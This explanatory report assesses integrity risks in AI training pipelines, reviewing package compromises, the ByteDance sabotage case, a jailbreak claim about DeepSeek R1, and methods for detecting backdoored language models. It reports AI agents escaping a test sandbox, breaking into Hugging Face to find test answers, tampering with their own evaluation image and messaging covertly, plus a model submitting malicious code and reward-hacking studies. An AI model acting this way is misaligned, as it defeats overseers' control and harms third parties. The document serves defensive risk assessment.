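An attacker who can edit a data filter can add an exception for their own documents, so they don't have to search for a style of document that the filter misses. The filter would still do well in the developer's tests, and its log would show nothing unusual. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore counts data-cleaning tools as part of the supply chain, along with the crawlers that collect the text.

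An experiment has shown the same problem in evaluation. One common test repeatedly adds random noise to a model's inputs to certify that small changes will not alter its answers. Prabhu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson in which a malicious random-number generator made this test certify models that should not have passed. The certificate would be wrong even if the model and the test's own code were untouched.

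When combining probabilities, an assessor should account for attackers who can alter both the training code and the tests. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone tampers with the training code in a given year, and that tests catch 90% of such changes. The chance of an undetected change is then 0.1%. If half of these attackers can also alter the tests so that they catch nothing, the chance rises to 0.55%, even though tampering is no more likely and unaltered tests still catch 90% of changes. Separate permissions for training and evaluation code would bring the figure back down.

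Conversion scripts run last, often after the most thorough tests, so a tampered script can turn a checkpoint that passed its evaluation into a released file that would fail it. A second team would expose the change if it repeated the conversion elsewhere with the approved version of the script and compared the files.

Developers can also test the checks by giving a filter harmless documents that it should reject, or by running the evaluation code on a model with a known fault, and seeing whether they get the expected result. If they do, that is good evidence that the check has not stopped working, but weaker evidence that nobody has added a narrow exception for their own attack.

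### When AI agents write the code

AI agents now write much of the code at some companies that build the largest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and its models made the ratings behind the second. The first covers merged code in general, so the share for training code could be higher or lower.

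An outsider who can influence what an agent reads may no longer need a job at the company or a stolen account to introduce a fault, though these figures do not show that agents introduce more faults than people do. The same model may also write code for many parts of the pipeline, so a single fault in the model could affect training, filters and evaluation together. If that model also reviews the changes, the review is not independent, and the assessor should not count it as a separate safeguard.

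People also have less time to read each change if agents produce code faster than the company hires reviewers. It makes sense to spend that time on code where a small change can alter the whole model. Judging by the experiments above, that means the loss calculation, data loading, the network design, random seeds, filters, evaluation and conversion. A developer could require a person to approve any change to these, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

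Code review is useful because several of these attacks are visible in source code. A reviewer who understands the model can ask why the loss calculation creates new examples, why a fixed function reads the raw input, or why the data loader ranks examples before choosing them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that inspection can discover their attack, and they recommend careful review of every change. But none of the experiments in this section measured how often reviewers succeed. An assessor can reasonably give review some credit when the reviewer is independent and the change is small and readable. Review deserves almost no credit for a precompiled library, because the reviewer sees only the library's name and version number.

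## What incidents, scans and surveys show

Experiments show what an attacker could do to a model. Evidence of whether anyone has done it comes from incidents, scans of public models and surveys of practitioners. Intruders have repeatedly reached the software and storage that AI developers rely on, and in most known cases they stole passwords and data. Nobody has publicly proved that an outsider secretly altered a finished model in any of the cases below, so such attacks either are rare or go unnoticed.

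### Packages that stole credentials

In December 2022, an attacker targeted people who installed the nightly version of PyTorch, an early build with the latest changes. This version needed a small package that the project kept on its own site. The attacker published a malicious package with the same name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish and from which Python programmers install most of their libraries. The standard installation tool installed that one instead. According to PyTorch, anyone who used that tool to install the Linux nightly version between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package.

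When a program loaded it, the package uploaded the machine's environment variables (which often contain passwords), the user's login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected. Wiz (2022) notes that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims had no obvious way to verify this.

Attackers have twice compromised LiteLLM, a package that passes a company's requests to models from many providers and so often holds the access keys for all of them. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. The company behind LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool it used to scan its code for security problems. Customers who ran the official container image (a ready-made bundle of software) were not affected,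 because that image specifies the exact version of every package. The company and an outside reviewer later checked the last 20 versions and found no sign of earlier tampering (LiteLLM, 2026).

The March supply chain attack on LiteLLM did a lot of damage in forty minutes. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 company domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco.

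The second attack came on 21 October. LiteLLM believes an intruder got into one of its internal systems, found engineers' GitHub tokens in the logs and took over three of their accounts. The intruder used one account to change the release process and start a release, another to approve it and a third to delete the records. Requiring a second person's approval doesn't stop an attacker who controls both people's accounts. The one visible clue was that the build record for the container image listed a source repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen.

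The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, and the container images were available for about two and a half hours. The malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, so a training job in the same environment would have run it too. It collected cloud logins, keys and the login files of several AI coding tools.

Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, was the next target. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two malicious releases on 17 November. PyPI blocked the first, but the attacker still had permission to publish and uploaded another. The code copied credential files, including those for Hugging Face, and requested new access tokens from cloud services. None of the published analyses explains how the attacker got permission to publish.

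These four incidents support the view that attackers mostly use compromised packages to steal credentials and other private data. In a fifth well-known case, however, attackers used Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, to mine cryptocurrency on its users' machines in December 2024. None of the five is known to have altered a model. These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so a percentage based on them would be unreliable.

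Besides stealing, the attackers could have changed a checkpoint or a training script, because the October version of LiteLLM installed a second component that kept checking a file on GitHub for the address of more code to run. The file was empty when researchers at the security firm Socket looked at it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The main integrity concern is whether they changed any of the public models stored there.

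The available evidence suggests that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not tamper with its public models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. According to that reconstruction, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

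However, the agents did write to the platform. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they published malicious datasets to break in, then used public dataset repositories to pass commands and store stolen files. They did not disguise these additions as training data, and nobody has reported that the additions corrupted an existing dataset.

The agents could have done much more harm. One of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Anyone else could have found them too. If an intruder used one of these credentials to replace a model, the change would look like the owner's work unless someone matched it to other evidence of the attack.

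The accounts of what happened to Hugging Face's source code seem to conflict. OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private repository, proposed a change and triggered the automatic checks, but that the proposal was closed and its branch deleted without a merge. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's review confirmed write access but found no unauthorised commits or branches. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports the narrower finding that no unauthorised change shipped, which is consistent with OpenAI's account. The evidence is strongest for published packages and container images, because Hugging Face compared them with the expected hashes.

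### Problems inside OpenAI's own training

The same agents also replaced a trusted container image in an internal OpenAI store with one of their own. A later test could have run this image, which would have given the agents control over part of their own evaluation. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any job had used the image.

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a server meant only for software packages. Some later used that server to reach the internet. The research model behind most of the July intrusion was trained during this period.

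Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have accidentally trained models to become better at hacking. This is plausible because if an agent solves a task by getting round a restriction and the scoring program rewards the answer, training makes that behaviour more likely. The developer would then have a model it did not mean to build, without any outside attack. Confirming this would require comparing such a model with a similar one trained in a properly sealed environment. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

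Understanding AI also describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute's safety tests in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted a malicious update to a real open-source project. The project's owner spotted the code and rejected it. Human review stopped the tampering in this case, but a single success does not establish how often review works.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known allegation of deliberate interference with training concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The public evidence comes from company statements, a lawsuit and rumours, which deserve different weight.

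In October 2024, ByteDance announced that it had dismissed the intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project in its commercial technology team. It said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. In November, Chinese media reported that the company had sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had altered code to attack the team's training. A lawsuit is more formal than a press statement, but the allegation is still one side's claim, and the former intern reportedly denied responsibility.

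Rumours on Chinese social media claimed that the attack had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called a serious exaggeration. Some posts also said the attacker used a malicious model file that ran code when a colleague opened it. This is technically possible, but the posts are not good evidence that it happened.

If ByteDance's account is correct, this was sabotage by someone with legitimate access, and no released model changed. An assessor can reasonably use the case as evidence that insiders are a real threat. It is weak evidence about hidden backdoors, because runs that keep failing attract attention, which a backdoor is designed to avoid.

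### Companies that supply training data

A company that produces training data for several developers is an attractive target, because one intrusion could affect all of them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The attackers got in through the March compromise of LiteLLM.

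The Next Web (2026) reported that the stolen material came to about four terabytes, including recordings of video interviews and 939 gigabytes of source code. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* describes the total as a claim by the hacking group Lapsus$ that Mercor had not confirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the attackers had seen its training data.

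The public evidence shows theft, not altered training examples. But an intruder who can copy a supplier's files may also be able to edit them, so a customer needs to ask whether the examples delivered after the breach match what the experts wrote. Stolen project material could also help an attacker who later writes poisoned examples, because it shows what the developer asks for and so how to make them look normal.

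The table compares the incidents. "None shown" means that there is no public proof that a model was altered, though one may have been.

| Incident | Way in | Time exposed | Reach | Taken or changed | Altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | Package with a copied name | 25–30 December | Linux users who installed the nightly version | Passwords, login keys, files | None shown |
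| ByteDance, 2024 | Intern, according to the company | Not established | One research project, according to the company | Training disrupted | No released model, according to the company |
| LiteLLM, 24 March 2026 | Probably a security-scanning tool | About 40 minutes | About 2,500 company domains | Credentials and other data | None shown |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Compromised LiteLLM package | Not established | Supplier to several large developers | Company and personal data; full amount unconfirmed | None shown |
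| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malicious datasets and exposed credentials | 11–13 July | 41 data-processing workers and several internal systems | Five datasets read, credentials and code copied, one private repository modified | None shown |
| LiteLLM, 21 October 2026 | Engineers' stolen tokens | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, about 2.5 hours for container images | Package with about 23 million downloads a week | Cloud logins, keys, AI tool logins | None shown |
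| Microsoft agent-framework, 17 November 2026 | Unknown | Not reported | Package with about 193,000 downloads a month | Credentials; new cloud tokens requested | None shown |

The download figures measure how popular the packages are, not how many people installed a malicious version. The number who installed one is usually much smaller and often unknown.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

The table omits one widely repeated claim because the evidence for it is weak. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher, backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. If the claim is true, it is a real case of an outsider compromising a model just by publishing text.

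The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). Pliny's GitHub repository contained jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training, for more than 25 models. The post gives a single prompt that mentions Pliny and asks R1 to look up these methods and apply them to itself. R1 then ignored its restrictions. The post states that this worked without an internet connection, and concludes that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training.

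This conclusion needs more evidence than one successful prompt. The post does not report how often the prompt worked, compare it with similar prompts or show that R1 could reproduce text from the repository. At least three other explanations are possible.

R1 may simply have been easy to jailbreak. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 refused none of the 50 harmful requests in their test. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) also examined R1's safeguards, alongside those of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With safeguards that weak, many prompts might have worked equally well, and Pliny's name may have had no effect.

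R1 may also have learned about Pliny from ordinary web pages and adopted the role the prompt described. In that case, training data would have contributed to the result without anyone planting a backdoor.

The model could also have read the text during the conversation. The Stack reported that Pliny jailbroke another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max, at about the same time by having its search tool find instructions that Pliny had put online months earlier. Text that a model finds through search does not change its weights, although some observers called that poisoning too. Figueroa and Pliny rule out that R1 read the text this way, but they do not describe how they checked.

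These explanations would be fairly easy to test because DeepSeek released R1's weights. A researcher could run the model offline, send the prompt many times, and then repeat the test with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If the invented name worked equally well, the supposed trigger would be irrelevant. The researcher could also try the prompt on a comparable model trained before the repository existed.

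R1 may well have been trained on Pliny's repository, since developers routinely collect public code from GitHub. But nobody has shown that such training created a backdoor, and Banerjee and Aarne's report adds no independent evidence, so an assessor should treat the case as unconfirmed.

### Scans of public models and datasets

Scans of model-sharing sites cover far more files than incident reports do, but they mostly look for malicious code, not backdoors in the weights. Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. The models exploited the pickle format, and researchers were still finding such models a year later, despite new safeguards.

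*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful scan for estimating how common these files are. The researchers worked with the Chinese financial company Ant Group, which kept its own copy of Hugging Face. Their tool unpacked model files and dataset-loading scripts, traced what their code would do and looked for known malicious patterns. In about three months, it checked more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. It found 91 malicious models and nine malicious loading scripts, or about one model in 7,700 and one dataset in 20,000. The malicious code mainly gave attackers remote control of a machine, stole browser passwords or collected information about the system.

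Commercial scanners produce much larger numbers. In April 2025, the security company Protect AI reported that it had scanned 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and found "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. This is about 3.7%, nearly 300 times the rate Zhao and colleagues found. Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. A scanner can flag a file as suspicious just because it contains an operation that could be misused, and many legitimate models contain such operations.

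JFrog claimed in 2025 that its scanner could eliminate more than 96% of the false alarms from existing scanners on Hugging Face. The company has a commercial interest in this figure, but the figure is consistent with the gap between the two scans. An assessor who reads that thousands of public models are "unsafe" should therefore ask how many of them a person checked.

None of these counts estimates how many models have backdoors. A model with altered weights and no malicious code would pass all of these scans, and so would a dataset with poisoned examples and a harmless loading script. Carlini and colleagues' search for poisoned images covered only the expired-domain method.

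### What practitioners report

Surveys can reveal incidents that a company has not published, but only if someone there noticed them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. They worried most about data poisoning, yet 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. The sample is small and predates today's chatbots, and worry about an attack does not show that it has happened.

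Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. Organisations that had experienced threats, or that expected to become targets, had put more defences in place. This is sensible, but it could also leave attacks unnoticed, because an organisation that has never noticed one has less reason to pay for the checks that might reveal it.

Evidence also suggests that academic research overstates what attackers can do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers. The attacks were relevant to real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would seldom have in practice. This makes some poisoning attacks less likely than the experiments suggest, especially by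 outsiders. The finding is less reassuring about employees and suppliers because they already have much of that information.

All three surveys took place before AI agents began writing much of the code at large developers. They also asked mainly about machine learning in general, not the training of large language models, so they are weak evidence about current practice at the companies with the most capable models.

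### How a stolen password could lead to an altered model

Package attacks usually result in theft, which threatens confidentiality. They can also threaten integrity, because many credentials let their holder change files as well as read them, so a risk assessment should record both threats.

The early steps of an attack that replaces a model checkpoint have all happened. The malicious agent-framework package copied Hugging Face credential files, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found credentials with write access. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the intruder used stolen tokens to publish altered software under the company's name. An attacker with write access to a model repository or a company's storage could replace a checkpoint in much the same way. Microsoft's Lazarus experiment suggests that changing a few neurons could add a backdoor. Anyone who then downloaded the file, or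 resumed training from it, would have a compromised model.

An attacker could also use stolen access to change training code or data. If a developer generates training examples by sending prompts through a gateway such as LiteLLM, someone who controls the gateway could alter the answers before the developer receives them. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

Attackers can use stolen credentials within hours. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the security company Wiz saw the October attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after taking them. The attacker was checking whether the credentials gave access to AI models, which Wiz linked to a common scheme in which criminals run models at the victim's expense. In a few cases, the attacker also listed the victim's accounts and access keys.

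Changing stolen passwords stops the attacker from using them again, but some access can continue. StepSecurity, one of the companies that analysed the agent-framework attack, warned that replacing stored passwords does not cancel identity tokens that a cloud service has already issued. Changing passwords does not undo anything the attacker has already changed, so a developer that has lost credentials should also compare its weights, data and training code with hashes recorded before the theft.

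### Rare or unnoticed

Few criminals probably alter models, because stolen credentials are useful immediately, whereas a backdoor is useless until someone deploys the model where the attacker can exploit it. Intruders with broad access have also tended to pursue simpler aims. The October attacker looked for computing power, and the agents at Hugging Face looked for test answers even though they had write access to other people's repositories.

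The public record would look much the same if some attackers had altered models without anyone noticing. Security companies routinely scan new PyPI packages, and malware that sends passwords to an outside server leaves traces in files and network traffic. Altered weights leave neither kind of trace while the model is running normally. The model's developer and customers are the most likely to look for alterations, but they may have no clean copy for comparison.

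Even conspicuous intrusions can go unrecognised for some time. OpenAI's agents took control of its package server on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to a test but said there was no need to stop it. They discovered the full compromise on 5 July, after the agents overloaded the server. At Hugging Face, according to noze, several security tools detected parts of the attack, but nobody connected the warnings in time. A simple search of the logs later found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest. In October, the intruder at LiteLLM deleted some of the records investigators needed.

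Companies also decide how much to publish. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasts the victim's 23-page account with what OpenAI had released by late July, although OpenAI published a long report in August. A developer that found a backdoor before release could discard the model without disclosing it, and the case would be missing from the public record.

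The less likely attacks are to become public, the less we can conclude from having no known cases. Suppose attackers have altered N models and each case has the same independent chance d of becoming public. The probability that none has become public is (1 − d)ᴺ. If d is 50%, there is only a 3% chance that five attacks would all remain unknown. If d is 5%, that chance is 77%, and it would take 59 attacks to bring it below 5%. Nobody knows the true value of d, but it is probably much lower for backdoors than for malicious packages.

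The lack of proven cases is fair evidence that careless tampering by criminals is uncommon, because frequent attacks of that kind would probably have produced at least one by now. It should do little to lower an assessor's estimate of the threat from a government or an insider who wants a lasting backdoor. Such an attacker would make few changes, choose targets carefully and avoid using the access for anything that might attract attention.

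## How well tests find a compromised model

If a customer cannot tell from the public record whether attackers have altered a model, the model itself may be their only evidence. The table lists the main black-box and white-box methods for auditing it, including one that needs the training data.

| Method | Access it needs | What it assumes about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour | Prompts and answers | A test prompt sets off the behaviour, and someone can recognise it |
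| Reconstructing the trigger | Weights and a lot of computing power | There is a trigger, and its effect is measurable |
| Analysing weights | Weights, and usually similar models already known to be clean or backdoored | The attack leaves a statistical mark on the weights |
| Reading activations | A way to record the model's internal calculations | The calculations look different when the trigger is present |
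| Comparing with the base model | Both sets of weights | The base model is clean |
| Tracing to training data | The training data and an example of the bad behaviour | Someone has already noticed the behaviour |

### Testing behaviour

The method that takes the least work is to ask the model many questions and look for answers that don't fit. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* describes a 2025 detector that combines two versions of this method. One measures how far the meaning of each answer departs from a baseline of safe answers. The other adds questions with known answers and checks that the model still answers them consistently. The paper claims 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms. If half the test cases were backdoored, that would mean the detector missed 15% of the backdoored cases.

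The detector can run while people use the model, so it could catch a trigger that nobody thought to test. But it is suited to behaviour that changes the meaning of an answer, and the worst behaviour may not change it. For example, Anthropic published a safe program and a vulnerable one from one of its sleeper-agent models, and the two look much alike. A reader needs to know about a particular kind of database attack to spot the difference.

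An attacker can also make the trigger harder to set off by accident. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as American-looking code and the name of a particular company. If the two conditions are independent and each appears in one of every 1,000 test prompts, both appear in one of every million.

### The TrojAI contests

The largest body of evidence on white-box detection comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran from 2020. It covered the case where a customer receives a finished model from an outside developer and has little or no access to the training data. In each round, the organisers trained a set of models, put backdoors in roughly half of them, and gave research teams some labelled examples. The teams wrote programs to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones.

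Reese and colleagues explain that the teams never saw the test models. Each team submitted its program in a sealed package, which the organisers ran on machines with no internet connection. This kept people from solving the problem by hand, so the contests measured only automatic detection. The organisers also ran the programs on the public training models to see how much of a good score came from overfitting to those examples.

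Over the whole programme, the organisers built 19,264 models. About 71% were image classifiers or older language-processing models, for tasks such as rating the sentiment of a review. The rest included malware detectors, object detectors and game-playing agents. Only 194, or 1%, were large language models, the largest with 9 billion weights.

Weight analysis was one of the two approaches that did best. It calculates statistics from a model's weights and compares them with those of reference models, without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models. In large ones, the mark a backdoor leaves is too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation. The results also depend on how the organisers built the models. In early rounds they trained each image classifier from scratch, so even clean models had very different weights. Later they added backdoors to pre-trained models,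 which changed the weights only slightly, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made weight analysis easier in some ways.

The other approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from a bad output to an input that would cause it. Neural Cleanse, an early version for image classifiers, reconstructs a possible trigger for every category and compares their sizes. If a tiny patch makes the model classify almost any picture as a speed-limit sign, while every other category needs a much larger change, the speed-limit category probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew, though it takes far more computing power.

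False alarms were a major problem throughout. When a detector finds an input with a strange effect, the cause may be a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. Researchers can construct small input changes that fool clean classifiers, and models also learn false shortcuts by themselves, such as predicting a cow wherever there is grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and an attacker could exploit them much like planted ones.

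The organisers tried to reduce the confusion by training models that were accurate and hard to fool, and left out models that missed their accuracy standard. The teams still had to write filters for false alarms. A public model-sharing site has no such standard, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms there than in the contests.

Success with one type of model seldom carried over to another, so the teams had to do substantial new work for each. Language models were the hardest case. A program can adjust the pixels of an image in tiny steps towards a suspected trigger, but text is made of separate tokens, with too many combinations to try them all. A trigger can also be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these problems make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest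 models.

The contest evidence on large language models is also thin. The first such round had 12 models for training and 12 for testing. If half the test models were clean, a detector that cleared all six could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 39%, by the 95% calculation used earlier for tests that find no failures. The next round had 136 test models, which would lower that bound to about 4% on the same assumption. But it gave teams only 11 models for training, compared with 1,000 in the first image round.

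### Finding triggers in language models

One way to avoid the impossible search for a trigger is to recover it from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on two findings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so an auditor can extract fragments of those examples. A trigger also produces unusual patterns inside the model and in its outputs.

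According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft's backdoor scanner first extracts text the model has memorised and picks out suspicious strings. It then tests whether the model attends to each string in isolation and whether the string makes the output much less random, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. An approximate version of a trigger often activates the backdoor, so the auditor doesn't need to find the exact one. The scanner needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the backdoor.

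*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) trained to give one fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, whose outputs vary. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights.

This result is better than TrojAI's conclusion would suggest, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as 21%, which would make the scanner useless for searching a large public collection where backdoors are rare. The method also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. An attacker who edits neurons directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus attack, need not train the model on poisoned text, so there may be nothing to extract.

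Triggers that are ideas instead of strings remain difficult to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as the belief that it is a certain year. They assumed that the auditor already knows what the backdoor does, which is a considerable advantage. Their method is to find a change to the model's internal calculations that produces the bad action, then interpret that change to infer what would trigger the action. It succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

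### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses them to predict something about the model, such as whether it is about to misbehave. The best-known test of this idea is Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), which used the models from the company's earlier sleeper-agent experiment.

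The researchers built a probe from just two short texts. Both contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations from a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then scored each new prompt by how far the model's activations lay along that direction.

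The probe's scores separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that a randomly chosen triggering prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method worked on models with different triggers and different bad behaviours. The probe used only the prompt, so it could flag a triggering prompt before the model wrote anything.

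Anthropic's own controls make the result less impressive. The probe found no such separation in a model without a backdoor, as it should. But probes built from questions with plainly true or false answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The backdoor had apparently made triggered prompts so distinctive that many directions would separate them from other prompts. The researchers suggest that this may be partly a side effect of how they inserted the backdoors, and a different method might not produce it.

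A probe can also detect a backdoor only when the model is given a prompt containing the trigger. This makes probes more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving one before release, when the trigger may never appear. A high AUROC doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold. As with scans of public models, even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce more alarms than reviewers can check.

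### Detecting a backdoor and disabling it

In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether a direction that predicts when a backdoor will activate can also be used to switch it off, by pushing the activations the opposite way. It tested this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights, using steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs.

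A direction built from six of Anthropic's probe questions worked no better than random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but building it requires knowing the trigger, and finding the trigger is the harder problem.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's because the two studies tested different things. A probe needs only a signal that accompanies the backdoor, while steering has to change whatever causes the behaviour. *Ghost Hunt* therefore gives little reason to doubt that probes can detect the backdoors Anthropic tested, but it is a reason not to count a successful probe as a remedy. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a repaired model may be worse than its scores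 suggest.

Other repairs have had mixed results. Reese and colleagues write that when researchers trained sleeper agents on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, some models became better at recognising their triggers and hid the backdoor better. Targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway, was more effective. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

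Repair also harms normal performance, so a customer who repairs a clean model loses accuracy for nothing, as Reese and colleagues point out. A repaired model can also pass a test while still containing what the repair was meant to remove. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge and found that most of them seemed to hide the knowledge instead.

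### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor who has the original weights can focus on what changed. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Since the size and spread of the changes can't reveal a backdoor installed by ordinary fine-tuning, researchers have tried to work out what the changes do.

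*Watch the Weights* (2025) presents a way to find and monitor behaviours added by fine-tuning. It uses the weights of the base and fine-tuned models, but none of the fine-tuning data. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base. This comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour in models that had backdoors or other traits planted in them. But such models may be unusually easy to audit, because researchers often make them by fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour, which can leave a strong trace. An attacker could instead mix the same behaviour into a large and varied dataset.

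Both methods need the base model, and neither would reveal a backdoor that was already in it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead uses a reference model that the auditor builds. The auditor trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on harmless prompts, as *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* explains. The copy matches the suspect well on other harmless prompts but not where hidden behaviour affects the activations. The mismatch also appears on prompts that only resemble the trigger, which can help the auditor search for it.

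The researchers tried this on backdoored models that other teams had made. One, a 7-billion-weight Llama model, insulted the user after a marker about deployment, and the method ranked phrases about deployment first. Another dropped its safety rules when a passage from an old play surrounded the request, and the method picked out role-play in the voice of an archaic character. None of the prompts the method found activated the backdoors. An auditor would therefore have a good lead but no demonstration that anything was wrong, and would still need a clean model to start from.

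### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Once someone has seen a model misbehave, an investigator with the training data can look for the cause. CodeTracer, a system from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas, does this for insecure code. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026), a language model first summarises what is unsafe about the code. A search then narrows the training files to 500 candidates with similar logic, and the language model judges each one.

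The researchers hid a few poisoned examples among more than a million Python files. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of them, at about 33 cents per case, and removing the files it identified brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The false-alarm rate is harder to interpret because the three unsafe patterns in the study are also common in clean code. A low rate means little unless the clean files included enough code with those patterns.

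CodeTracer is useful for finding out how an attack happened and which other models may have learned from the same files. It cannot certify a new model, because it needs an example of the bad behaviour to start from. Because it searches for training code that resembles the bad output, it would also be poorly suited to the Phantom Transfer attack, in which the harmful data looks unrelated to what the model learns.

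### What auditors find when they don't know the answer

Most detection studies test one method at a time. Auditing exercises are closer to real work, because the auditors choose their own methods and don't know what they are looking for. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read answers, failed.

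This is encouraging evidence for giving auditors more access, but four teams and one model are a very small sample. The hidden objective also had no trigger, so it could influence many ordinary conversations. The training data contained documents describing the scoring errors, which gave the teams a clue that an attacker would try not to leave.

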